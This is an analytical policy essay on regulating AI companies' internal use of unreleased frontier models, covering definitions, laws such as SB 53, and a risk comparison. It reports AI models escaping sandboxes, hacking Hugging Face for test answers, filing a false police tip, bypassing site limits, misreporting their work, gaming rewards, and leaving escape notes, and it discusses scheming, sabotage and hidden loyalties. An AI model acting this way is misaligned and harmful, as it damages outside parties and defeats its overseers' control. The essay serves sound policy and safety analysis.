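# Restricting AI development that the public cannot see: what to limit, and how to base rules on uncertain information

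## AI work that happens before or without a public release

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, use those models internally before releasing them, and never release some of them. Staff use them to write software, run experiments, test other models and prepare the next generation. Outsiders cannot observe most of this work. Most government rules on AI focus on a model's release, and since about 2025 researchers, legislators and some developers have debated whether the rules should also cover what happens before then.

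### From training run to release

To build a frontier model, a developer first runs a very large computation called pre-training. The developer passes text and other data through a neural network on thousands of specialised chips and adjusts the network's internal numbers (its weights) until the network predicts the data well. Further training shapes how the model uses what it has learned. In reinforcement learning, for instance, the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for passing tests, which makes it more likely to repeat whatever it did to pass. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests. The resulting weights are stored in a file that only the developer has at first. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model.

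OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides the company's work with a model into three stages, with a safety review before each move to the next. In the research stage, staff train and test the model inside sandboxes, which are computing environments that restrict what it can reach. In internal deployment, employees use it for practical work. In external deployment, people and organisations outside the company get access. Early on, OpenAI cannot yet be confident of a model's alignment (whether it behaves as its makers intend), so it relies mostly on containment and monitoring. It now thinks frontier training should have no live internet access.

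Developers test models throughout development. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes fixed sets of test tasks, observation of models in real use, and AI agents that try to provoke bad behaviour. All of these methods are imperfect. A model may recognise a test and act differently in it, sometimes behaving worse than it would in real use. OpenAI found that models inclined to reason about what an evaluator wanted respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Developers also use signs of misalignment that appear during reinforcement learning to decide whether to continue or change the training. A developer therefore has a fair amount of evidence about a model's hazards, though of mixed quality, before anyone outside can try it.

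In practice, the stages overlap. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites two disclosures by Anthropic about its Claude Mythos Preview model. Anthropic set aside 24 hours to stress-test the model's alignment before wide internal use, and staff then used it widely while it was still in development. Internal use can begin long before release, as with GPT-4, which OpenAI's staff had for six months before the public did.

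### Why most rules begin at release

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) traces the focus on release to product regulation. Product law is based on the assumption that a company finishes developing a product before deploying it and that the danger comes from use outside the company, so legal duties begin when the product enters the market. The definitions in recent AI legislation rest on the same assumption. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, though each has separate duties to report on internal use. A federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, defines deployment as release outside the developer's custody and prohibits deployment without compliance, so the prohibition does not apply to a model kept in-house, however capable it is.

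The EU's AI Act is less clear about systems used only inside a company. Its duties for general-purpose models refer to placing a model on the market. But one of its recitals treats a model as placed on the market once the provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service, and "putting into service" includes supply for the provider's own use. Kwon and Casper think most internal systems would come under the Act this way, though this reading was untested when they wrote in January 2026.

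Developers' own policies used to work in a similar way. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, OpenAI could not release a model at the "High" level until it had sufficiently reduced the risks. The framework required safeguards during development, regardless of release plans, only at "Critical", the level above. By August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* had reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* quotes Amelia Glaese, an OpenAI vice president, on new requirements for safe development that vary with the level of risk.

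AI systems can harm people outside the company developing them even before release. It was reasonable to assume otherwise, because companies routinely test unreleased products on their own premises and the damage from failures usually stays there. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* compares such testing to a carmaker letting employees race modified trucks inside a sealed arena, where they may wreck the trucks but won't hurt anyone on the street. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told the publication that AI is more like a new aircraft that crashes on a test flight and lands on people who never boarded. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed a very similar failure, in which internal models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

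Regulators in other hazardous fields also oversee work before it reaches the market, when its risks are least understood. Kwon and Casper point to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps inspectors on site at nuclear facilities, and the Food and Drug Administration, which receives trial protocols and results before and during drug testing.

### Two meanings of "internal deployment"

Definitions of internal deployment differ. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a study from the testing organisation Apollo Research, define it as making an AI system available "exclusively for the developing organization". Kwon and Casper use nearly the same words, but add that the system must be operational, doing tasks and producing value, which separates deployment from development. Charnock and colleagues reject the exclusivity requirement and include any model that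 does privileged tasks within a developer, whether or not the public can also use it. Privileged tasks are those that materially shape the developer's research, development or operational infrastructure: AI research, machine learning engineering, generating training data, evaluating models, safety research, and maintaining core systems.

Under the exclusive definition, a model that writes its developer's training code stops being internally deployed on the day the developer puts it on sale, even though it keeps the same job and permissions. Charnock and colleagues argue that outside availability makes no difference to most concerns (how much autonomy the model has, what controls surround it, how far it has automated research). Kwon and Casper's opening example, Claude Code, fits poorly with their definition because Anthropic also sells that programming tool.

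The privileged-task test can also miss some internal uses of powerful models. Kwon and Casper also mention Elon Musk's announcement that Grok, built by his company xAI, would read every post and watch every video on his social network, more than 100 million a day, to match users with content. This would apply a powerful model in-house to a great deal of personal data, but it is hard to describe as shaping AI research or infrastructure.

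Models that only the developer can use raise some distinct problems. Outsiders have trouble judging what such a model can do, and therefore what a thief would gain by stealing it. Charnock and colleagues propose the separate term "unreleased models" for these, and that division seems better for writing rules. "Internal deployment" can then mean any work a model does inside the organisation that built it, including Grok's reading. A limit on automated AI research would apply to a public model doing that research, and a security rule could still single out models that nobody outside has examined.

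### How use inside a company differs from public use

The same underlying model can pose quite different risks inside and outside the company that developed it. Kwon and Casper compare these risks along several dimensions.

| | Public use | Use inside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Refusal training, content filters, usage restrictions | Often lighter; staff may run "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request |
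| Access | Metered and logged, through a fixed interface with limited permissions | Staff can change instructions, behavioural guidelines and tool connections; models can call on other models |
| Tasks | Serving customers, with little reach into sensitive data | AI research, analysis of detailed user data, company strategy |
| Stability | Distinct versions, because customers need compatibility | Continual retraining, copying and integration, with no natural checkpoint |
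| What outsiders see | User reports, independent research, press coverage, rivals' scrutiny | What the company chooses to disclose |

Internal systems may combine broader access with weaker safeguards. A chatbot on a public website cannot run code on its maker's servers. An internal research system may be able to read the company's codebase, write experimental code and launch training runs, and the version staff use may lack refusal training. Stix and colleagues argue that a company improves a product's safety before release partly to satisfy customers and protect its reputation, and that this pressure is weaker for systems used inside the company. Safeguards also tend to reduce capability somewhat, which gives staff a reason to prefer versions without them.

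Stix and colleagues called their comparison speculative in April 2025 and found no public evidence about what permissions internal systems had. The evidence about what tasks these systems do has since become much stronger. Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude wrote over 80% of the company's internal code, according to Transformer. OpenAI disclosed that the share of its computing power devoted to writing internal AI code had risen a hundredfold over six months. The evidence about safeguards is now more mixed. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI extended monitoring to all internal deployments that use tools, so in that respect an employee's use of a model may get closer oversight than Kwon and Casper's comparison suggests.

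Kwon and Casper's broadest claim is that internal deployment is upstream of public deployment, because a company that uses its best models to design experiments and training methods is determining what it can release later and how soon. Outsiders who examine only the released product see the results of those choices too late to influence them.

### The position in late 2026

The gap between the models AI companies hold and those they sell became a public matter in the autumn of 2026, when OpenAI said on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due out in October. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, which carried the Wall Street Journal's story, reported that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without human help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had got worse in two respects. It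 was not always honest with users about what it had or had not done. It also went ahead without asking permission, and at times turned to outside tools and services where that might be unsafe.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra concerned its public launch. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports Jain's remark that OpenAI keeps a particularly high bar for models it releases to users, which suggests a lower bar for models it does not release. Neither news report establishes whether OpenAI's staff kept using GPT-6.1 Astra. The week before, OpenAI had paused training on its most capable systems, which are separate from GPT-6.1 Astra, after an agent got through a gap in its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. New monitoring flagged that incident within 15 minutes. Mint notes that many of the publicly known security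 incidents with OpenAI's agents involved internal models that the company never intended to release.

Two months later, *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), a report for the news site Axios, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic. They said both companies held unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, that these models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed the models could be released safely. Some sources thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating a middle option of keeping the strongest models in-house permanently.

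The sources are anonymous, and their claims need to be weighed separately. The claim that the unreleased models are much stronger is well supported, since some of the results are public. A mathematician at Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open for more than 150 years, with the help of an unreleased research version of Claude, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce proofs for hundreds of mathematical problems. OpenAI's own account of its training pause partly supports the claim about control. Outsiders have no good way to check how bad the problem is or whether the sources are right that it is getting worse.

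OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson addressed the idea of keeping models internal more directly, saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson said the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of models. That seems right, though incomplete. Withholding a model stops strangers from misusing it, but doesn't prevent an employee from stripping out the safety training, an intruder from stealing the weights, or the model from taking harmful actions while doing its assigned work. It also removes the users and independent researchers who might have noticed a fault.

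### Why a company would hold a model back, and why it would sell it

Safety is one reason to withhold a model, but Stix and colleagues expected commercial reasons to matter more as models improved. Researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most expensive labour. If a model could do their work, a company might go from having hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions, and the gain could be much larger than the income from selling access. Selling access would also give competitors the same help. They argue that in a market where the first company to reach human-level AI might keep its lead permanently, a developer could sensibly decide neither to release the model nor to disclose anything about it.

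Companies also have strong reasons to release their models. Training is a large fixed cost, and serving one more customer is cheap. Stix and colleagues cite estimates of $40 million to train GPT-4 and a few cents to answer a query. On those figures, a company that doesn't sell its model forgoes a great deal of money. Competition can encourage release too. OpenAI competes with Anthropic for software developers, and it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra a day before its annual conference for them. A company can combine private use with sales. It can use a model privately for months and then sell it or, as some people suggested to Axios, keep its strongest systems in-house and offer access through products for business, science and mathematics.

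The forecast that AI companies would stop selling their best models has so far come true only in part, but the companies now do more with models before release, or without releasing them at all. Most of that work is ordinary engineering, and a rule that covered all of it would stop a good deal of harmless research along with the dangerous part. Regulators also face a circular problem, which Kwon and Casper describe. To show that a rule applies to a company, a regulator needs facts such as the company's computing power and its models' capabilities and uses, but it can often demand those facts only after showing that the rule applies.

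A legislature that wants to act therefore has to decide which kinds of non-public AI work to restrict. It also has to decide what information is good enough to justify a restriction, given that the companies hold most of the facts and much of the other information is forecasts.

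## Which kinds of internal AI work are candidates for restriction

### Four tests

Four tests help identify which internal work with unreleased models might need restricting. A rule covering all of it would mostly apply to routine tasks such as debugging, email and spreadsheets.

The first question is whether an activity can harm people outside the company even if the company never releases the model. A model with an internet connection can cause such harm, as can an employee who uses an unreleased model to plan something harmful, but a model that summarises meeting notes is very unlikely to.

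Reversibility also matters. A company can't recall a copied file of model weights the way it can change a leaked password. In their search for precedents in other industries, Stix and colleagues focused most on biological agents, new chemicals and new pesticides, because harm from those products resembles harm from AI in how quickly, widely and irreversibly it can spread.

Notice concerns whether anyone outside the company would learn of a problem early enough to act on it. Employees will often see the signs first but may not recognise them, and a company that does recognise the problem may have commercial reasons to delay disclosing it.

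The last test is how much harm a restriction would do. Research on making models safe needs much the same models, tools and permissions as research on making them stronger, so a broad ban stops both. Vague wording adds to the harm, because a company that can't tell whether a project is restricted will either drop legitimate work or describe everything as permitted.

An activity that does badly on reach, reversibility and notice is a candidate for restriction. The burden of restricting it mostly affects the form the restriction should take. A heavy burden often rules out a ban but still allows conditions, such as isolating the model from other systems or requiring a second person's approval.

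### Building successor models

Developers use their current models to write and run the code that trains the next ones. By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers were producing about eight times as much code a day as in 2024, according to Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules*. According to the same article, no company has reached fully autonomous self-improvement, in which models develop better versions of themselves with little human involvement.

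Writing training code does no immediate harm outside the company, but the resulting model could turn out badly, through sabotage or by accident. Stix and colleagues worry that "scheming" models, which covertly pursue goals their developers never intended, might do so while working as AI researchers. Transformer describes how a model could sabotage research by altering some numbers, burying an inconvenient result or steering researchers towards dead ends, in a field where nobody knows the right answer beforehand. It also cites a Reuters report that an internal OpenAI model left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, on how agents could get free of the company's constraints. This is weak evidence of sabotage, because leaving notes is far less serious than corrupting a successor, and somebody found them.

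There is better evidence for accidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments (the tasks and scoring used to train a model) for a month in the spring. Anthropic had been producing environments faster than its systems could vet them. During the freeze, staff flagged over 10% for faults such as scoring that a model could cheat. To find out what these faults do, researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 exploitable environments. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other organisations' systems. Neither the same model before that training nor several public Claude models behaved as badly. The experiment shows that faults in training material can change a model's behaviour in situations quite unlike the original tasks. Companies now use models to help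 generate and curate that material, though the experiment doesn't show that models write worse material than people do.

A company can undo some training mistakes. In February Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after the model began gaming its rewards, and resumed from an earlier copy. This gets harder if a fault has passed through several generations of models, because the earlier copies may have it too. Outsiders can't see training runs, so they wouldn't notice a fault until a finished model misbehaved in public. Staff may miss faults too. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* repeats claims from inside the companies that some advanced models hide their reasoning or give misleading explanations of it.

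A ban on using AI agents to build the next model would also hinder safety work, because the same coding agents help build its monitoring tools and safety tests. The boundary is also hard to draw, since almost all engineering at an AI company helps the next model a little. Kwon and Casper find the same difficulty in existing laws, some of which exempt research without making clear where research stops and operational use begins. A workable limit would have to target a specific step, such as an untested model changing training code without human review.

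### Access to weights, training systems and the internet

More incidents support restricting access than any other kind of restriction. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. Staff had removed some of the safeguards that normally block hacking, to measure the most the models could do. The models were in an isolated environment but found a way onto the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might hold the answers to the test, and they broke into its production systems to get them. OpenAI (2026) said one of the models was a research prototype that it had never intended to release. The company has since deactivated and encrypted that model.

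Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion. OpenAI was slower to understand what had happened. One of its teams had seen signs of forbidden internet access in late May, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), but the company connected its models to the break-in only on 20 July. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". Hugging Face, an outsider, noticed only because it was the victim and had a capable security team. A hospital or a town council might have missed the intrusion.

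OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic reported on 30 July that Claude models had entered the real computer systems of three organisations during hacking tests, with the earliest cases dating from April. It found a fourth case, from January, only in August and disclosed it in September. The first search had missed some transcripts, the logs of what a model did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later, much wider search of about 481 million transcripts, which found nothing else as serious. In all four cases, the models could reach the internet without breaking out of the test environment, because the outside partner that built it had mistakenly left it connected. The models had been told they had no connection.

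LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, lists Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute among the other organisations that announced serious containment failures that summer. The AI Security Institute is a government body, so a restriction that covered only companies would miss some of the people who test unreleased models. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* also mentions a May incident involving RubyGems, a repository of shared software, that OpenAI did not report and that became public only later.

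Most unwanted actions are much less serious than a break-in. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes Claude models running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting forms they shouldn't have, bypassing restrictions on data, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

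The best-known case involved the Philadelphia police. On 18 July a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page concerned an unsolved murder, and the model filled in its tip form, claiming to have seen someone matching the description nearby. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the model's instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts and submitting anything destructive, but did not mention forms. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the police hadn't known about the tip until Anthropic contacted them, because the site had marked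 it as spam and never forwarded it. Anthropic's description of the impact seems fair, but the impact was limited largely because of the spam filter.

Two more cases from the October report are relevant to how broad a rule should be. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes an unreleased research model that submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or was closed. It also describes Claude Mythos 5 querying a state agency's database without paying the usual fee while an Anthropic researcher was using the model for ordinary work. A rule covering only safety tests would not have applied to the second case. The White House responded to Anthropic's report by requiring AI companies to notify affected parties, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake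 police tip*. That requirement helps outsiders only after the company has found the problem.

Whether harm can be undone depends on what the model can reach. Anthropic could apologise for a false tip, and Hugging Face could rebuild its servers, but nobody can undo the theft of a model's weights. Transformer suggests that an insider could get a model to hand over its weights, or that an escaped model could copy itself to a server the company doesn't control.

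Companies' restrictions on their own work show how disruptive limiting access can be. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and put its largest planned training run on hold. It estimated that the new monitoring used computing power equal to roughly 20% of the model use being monitored. The restrictions also disrupted safety research. OpenAI chose to move its safety and alignment work into the new, more secure environments first, while many other projects stayed paused. Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy that spring, before it knew of the incidents. These measures were a large burden, but they gave the companies time and improved security without ending the research. Smaller developers would find them harder to bear.

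The boundary is also clearer here than for building successors, because an engineer can check whether a test environment has an internet connection and who has permission to copy the weights. Some evaluations need live access, so a total ban would go too far, but a default of no connection with recorded exceptions is practical. In August, Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add language on containing models to the act, a House bill on frontier AI.

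### Research into weapons capability

Developers test whether their models could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon or carry out a serious cyberattack. Testers usually weaken or remove a model's safeguards to learn the upper limit of what it can do, so the version they test is the most dangerous one the company has.

The Hugging Face break-in shows that internal cyber work can harm people outside the company. Biological and chemical work, by contrast, can hurt people only after someone obtains materials and does laboratory work. That person could be an insider, or a thief who stole the model or its answers. Harm from a pathogen that spreads between people is among the hardest to reverse, whereas software makers can at least repair a flaw after an attack. Outsiders would probably learn that a weapon design had leaked only when someone tried to use it.

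Governments already restrict hazardous research before any product exists. Stix and colleagues surveyed rules on pathogens, chemicals and pesticides and found that regulators commonly limit who inside an organisation may handle the dangerous material, and require it to evaluate the risks and disclose safety information to selected recipients. The analogy to AI is useful but imperfect, because a regulator can list a pathogen and a laboratory can lock it in a freezer, whereas a general-purpose model's weapons knowledge is mixed in with its knowledge of medicine and chemistry.

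The strongest argument against restriction comes from cyber defence. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release and gave it to about 50 organisations that build or maintain critical software. By then the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release*. Defenders need the same skill as attackers to find such flaws first, so a ban on developing that skill would leave the flaws in place for others to find.

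Crude safeguards have already hindered defenders. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face's response team tried to use a leading lab's model against the intruding agent, but the model's safeguards blocked the work. The team switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. One company's experience with a filter on a released product is weak evidence about limits on internal research, but it suggests that anyone writing a rule on cyber capability should ask what defenders would use instead.

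If developers were banned from testing their models for weapons capability, they wouldn't know when a model was dangerous. It seems better to allow the tests but require strong isolation, a short list of approved staff, and a record of every time someone removes a model's safeguards. A separate ban on producing a working weapon design would block very little legitimate research, though investigators might struggle to tell a design from a test answer that happened to be correct.

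### Findings that are dangerous in themselves

Sometimes the hazard is knowledge that would be just as dangerous if a person had discovered it without AI. Knowledge of software flaws is the clearest real example. Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw that everyone had missed for 27 years, according to Mint's *How dangerous is Mythos, Anthropic’s new AI model?*.

A discovery in cryptography could do wider damage. Suppose a company's internal model found a fast way to break a common encryption method. Every organisation that relies on the method would have to change its systems to replace it, whereas a software maker can often fix a flaw with one update.

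The company in this example could publish the result at once, tell only the people who maintain the affected systems, tell the government, or say nothing and use the method itself.

Findings like these can affect people outside the company even if no one releases a model. The harm from a broken encryption method would also be hard to reverse, since an eavesdropper can record encrypted messages now and read them after finding a way to break the encryption. Whether the public gets any warning depends on what the company does with its discovery. If it published the method, outside experts could check the result and start on a replacement. If it told only the government, officials might urge people to change their encryption without saying why, which would give people a reason to hurry but little they could check. If it kept the method for its own use, the public would get no warning.

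Restricting security research would be a mistake, because nobody knows beforehand what it will find. A study of an encryption method can produce an attack or better evidence that the method is secure, and a ban would prevent both. A rule can instead govern how a company handles a dangerous result. It might require the company to limit who sees the finding and to tell the people who can fix the weakness before publishing it.

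Deciding whom companies must tell about the software flaws they find is difficult. Mint points out that the US government has long stockpiled undisclosed flaws, some of them in American products used abroad, to attack adversaries. If companies had to report only to the government, some reports would go to officials who would rather leave the flaw unfixed. Requiring companies to tell the maintainers of the affected software avoids that conflict, although it also means more people know about the flaw.

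### Secret use to gain power

A company's leaders, or officials with access to its models, could use AI that nobody else has to gain economic or political control. Stix and colleagues describe a scenario in which a company uses AI to speed up its own AI research, pulls far ahead of everyone else without the public knowing, and gains enough power to disrupt democratic institutions, either gradually or all at once. Secret AI labour would also remove an old safeguard. Seizing power has usually required many people to cooperate, and any of them could refuse or talk to a journalist.

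Someone with access to training could also give a model a hidden loyalty. The model would behave normally for almost everyone, but would favour a particular person, company or government when it could do so unobserved. If the developer then sold the model, customers, including any government agencies, would get the loyalty too. This abuse begins inside the company and can continue after release, so a test at release might come too late or miss the loyalty altogether.

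The evidence for secret seizures of power consists of reasoning about incentives, with no incident comparable to the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic's review of its training environments provides some indirect evidence. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings from automated monitors as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Those failures were accidental, and a saboteur who knew how the review worked would have a better chance of getting something past it.

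This activity is as bad as any on reach and reversibility. The people who would have to reverse a seizure of power might no longer hold office, or might answer to whoever took power. Outsiders would get little notice, because the plan depends on secrecy.

How much legitimate work a restriction would block depends on its wording. Companies lawfully compete, lobby and plan their strategy, and they use AI for all of it, so a ban on using AI to "gain power" would be too vague. A ban on secretly training a model to serve someone's private interests would interfere with almost no legitimate work. It would need an exception for researchers who plant a loyalty in a test model to practise finding it, much as Anthropic's researchers trained a model to misbehave. Companies could also stop any one executive from running the strongest models without a record that others can see. Stix and colleagues recommend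 a similar arrangement, with tiers of access and a board to oversee internal use.

Badly designed security rules can make the problem worse by confining powerful models to a few cleared people, who then gain an advantage over everyone else. In *Locked Down*, Leicht argues for security measures that also distribute power between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the executive and the legislature, and between government and outside parties.

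Existing proposals are weakest on government use. *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026), a brief for the Brennan Center for Justice, argues that safeguards have to cover risky non-public uses of advanced models as well as public releases. Many of those non-public uses could be on behalf of the state. Yet the FRONTIER Act excludes lawful activity by the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk. Current US laws and bills define that term roughly as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage.

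There are sensible reasons for the exclusion. Military work inherently carries a foreseeable risk of many deaths, and an AI regulator has little competence to judge a classified weapons programme. Congress also oversees defence and intelligence through its committees and budgets. Unlawful activity stays within the definition, so the exclusion would not protect officials who used a model to break the law.

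The word "lawful" is the weak point of the exclusion. When a programme is secret, the executive branch's own lawyers usually decide first whether it is legal, and a court may never hear about it. The exclusion could also apply to work a company does under a government contract. Stix and colleagues mention the possibility that frontier companies will merge with government projects or come under partial state control, and think many of the concerns about internal deployment would remain the same. The Super Intelligence Force, the federal body that receives reports of AI incidents, is part of the same executive branch whose activities the bill would exclude. Congress could narrow the exclusion by keeping the details of government work out of public filings but requiring a confidential report to its own committees, so that at least one other branch would know about the work without revealing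 it to adversaries.

The casualty and damage thresholds could also miss mass surveillance or a quiet takeover of a ministry, which might kill nobody and destroy no property. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports a similar warning from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, that industry proposals mostly target catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights and liberties.

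### Large-scale influence on users

A company can influence the public with a model that the public never uses directly. Kwon and Casper imagine a system with full access to behavioural data that studies people's emotional responses and social connections to keep them engaged. Such a system would affect people outside the company immediately and every day.

Only some effects of a ranking system can be reversed. A person can stop using an app, and a company can change the system overnight, but an election won't be rerun because a feed favoured one side. Users can't see which posts the model left out or why. Researchers can sometimes detect a pattern by comparing many accounts, but this takes time and rarely shows whether anyone intended the result.

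A restriction would cover much harmless or useful work. The same techniques filter spam, remove scams and find videos people want to watch, and there is no clear line between helping users find things and steering them. Conditions aimed at concealment, such as a ban on secretly favouring a political candidate, avoid most of this problem. For the rest, existing privacy and consumer law may be a better starting point than a rule on frontier models, because a fairly ordinary model can cause the harm.

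### Ordinary office and coding work

Most internal use of AI is writing, analysis and software. If a model writes a bad memo, someone rewrites it, and if it breaks a program, engineers restore the previous version. Outsiders wouldn't notice these mistakes and usually wouldn't need to, because the company bears nearly all of the loss. Models now write most of Anthropic's code, so any general limit on this work would amount to a limit on running the company.

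An agent that tidies up a website and an agent that edits the code for a training cluster are both coding, but with very different permissions. The state-database incident also began with a researcher's routine request. Exempting office work from special restrictions makes sense as long as access limits still apply when an office tool can reach the internet or sensitive systems.

### How the activities compare

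| Activity | Can harm outsiders without a release? | Hard to reverse? | Would outsiders notice in time? | Cost of a restriction | Restriction that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building successors | Indirectly, through the next model | Yes, if a fault spreads through several generations | Very unlikely | High; stops safety work too | Limits on particular steps, such as unreviewed changes to training code |
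| Access to weights, training systems or the internet | Yes; several real cases | Yes for stolen weights, less so for most intrusions | Sometimes, usually as victims | Moderate; companies have already paid much of it | No access by default, with recorded exceptions |
| Weapons capability research | Yes for cyber; through a leak or an insider for biological and chemical work | Yes, above all for pathogens | Unlikely before an attack | High for defenders if the rule is a ban | Conditions on testing; a ban on producing weapon designs |
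| Dangerous findings | Yes, if someone uses or leaks them | Often | Only if the discoverer tells them | High if the rule covers the research, low if it covers handling | Controlled handling and early warning to those who can fix the weakness |
| Secret use to gain power | Yes | Yes, possibly permanently | Very unlikely | Low for a precise ban, high for a vague one | A ban on hidden loyalties; shared oversight of the strongest models |
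| Influence on users | Yes, directly | Partly | Slowly, if at all | High for a broad rule | A ban on covert political steering; privacy and consumer law |
| Office and coding work | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely needed | Very high | None beyond the limits on access |

These categories overlap in practice. An agent might fix a bug, start a training run and look something up online in one afternoon. Kwon and Casper argue that no single checkpoint catches the combined risk when a system can call on other models and change the code they depend on. Rules about permissions handle this better than rules about purpose, because a permission leaves a technical record that an inspector can read, whereas a company can usually describe a project's purpose in a way that keeps it legal.

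The activities with the best evidence are also, so far, among the less harmful ones. Access failures have caused a series of documented incidents with modest damage. Secret seizures of power would be far worse, but the case for expecting them rests almost entirely on argument. The incident record is also biased because it depends on what developers detect. Leicht notes that the visible dangers have come from the most safety-conscious organisations, and attributes this to their having the strongest models for now. Anthropic learned of its January break-in about seven months later, when it scanned old logs that its first search had missed. A developer that kept no logs, or never searched them, would not have found the break-in.

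## What the law makes companies report about internal use

California, New York and Illinois had all enacted laws on frontier AI by October 2026, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute think tank. The EU has had rules for general-purpose models since August 2025. All of these laws require developers to report certain information to a government, and some of the duties expressly cover models that companies use in-house. These reports may be all that officials learn about a model that a company never sells.

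### California's quarterly summaries

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Every three months, each large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its frontier models. The statute, which GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces, lets a company choose "another reasonable schedule" if it tells the Office in writing, and the Office doesn't have to agree.

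The statute doesn't list what the confidential summaries must contain, so a two-page letter could comply. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that the bill also set no particular standards for developers' public disclosures, and only required them to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

Large developers must also publish a safety framework that describes how they review risks before deciding to release a model or "use it extensively internally", how they protect unreleased weights from theft, and how they manage the risk that a model evades oversight while staff use it. A company that breaks its own framework or misses a required report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it.

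Under a separate duty, all frontier developers, including smaller ones, must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it and state whether it involved internal use. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Companies send the Office incident reports and quarterly summaries through an online portal, which members of the public can also use to report incidents (Cal OES, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*).

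The statute requires the Office to review every incident report from a developer, but not the quarterly summaries. It exempts the summaries from the state's public records law and requires the Office to let only staff who need the information see them. Officials may pass incident reports and employees' reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but the clause that permits this doesn't mention the summaries. Starting on 1 January 2027, the Office must also send the Legislature an annual report with anonymised information about incidents, but the statute doesn't require that report to cover the summaries.

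The Legislature justified the secrecy by finding that releasing these documents could threaten public safety, which is a fair reason to withhold details. But the public cannot find out what the first year's summaries contained or whether anyone used them. Kwon and Casper's criticism applies even inside the Office, which receives summaries rather than test data or incident logs and cannot independently check whether a company's account is accurate.

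### The break-in that California did not count

SB 53's duty to report incidents has had one publicly known test. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California said the incident didn't meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), in the news site Mission Local.

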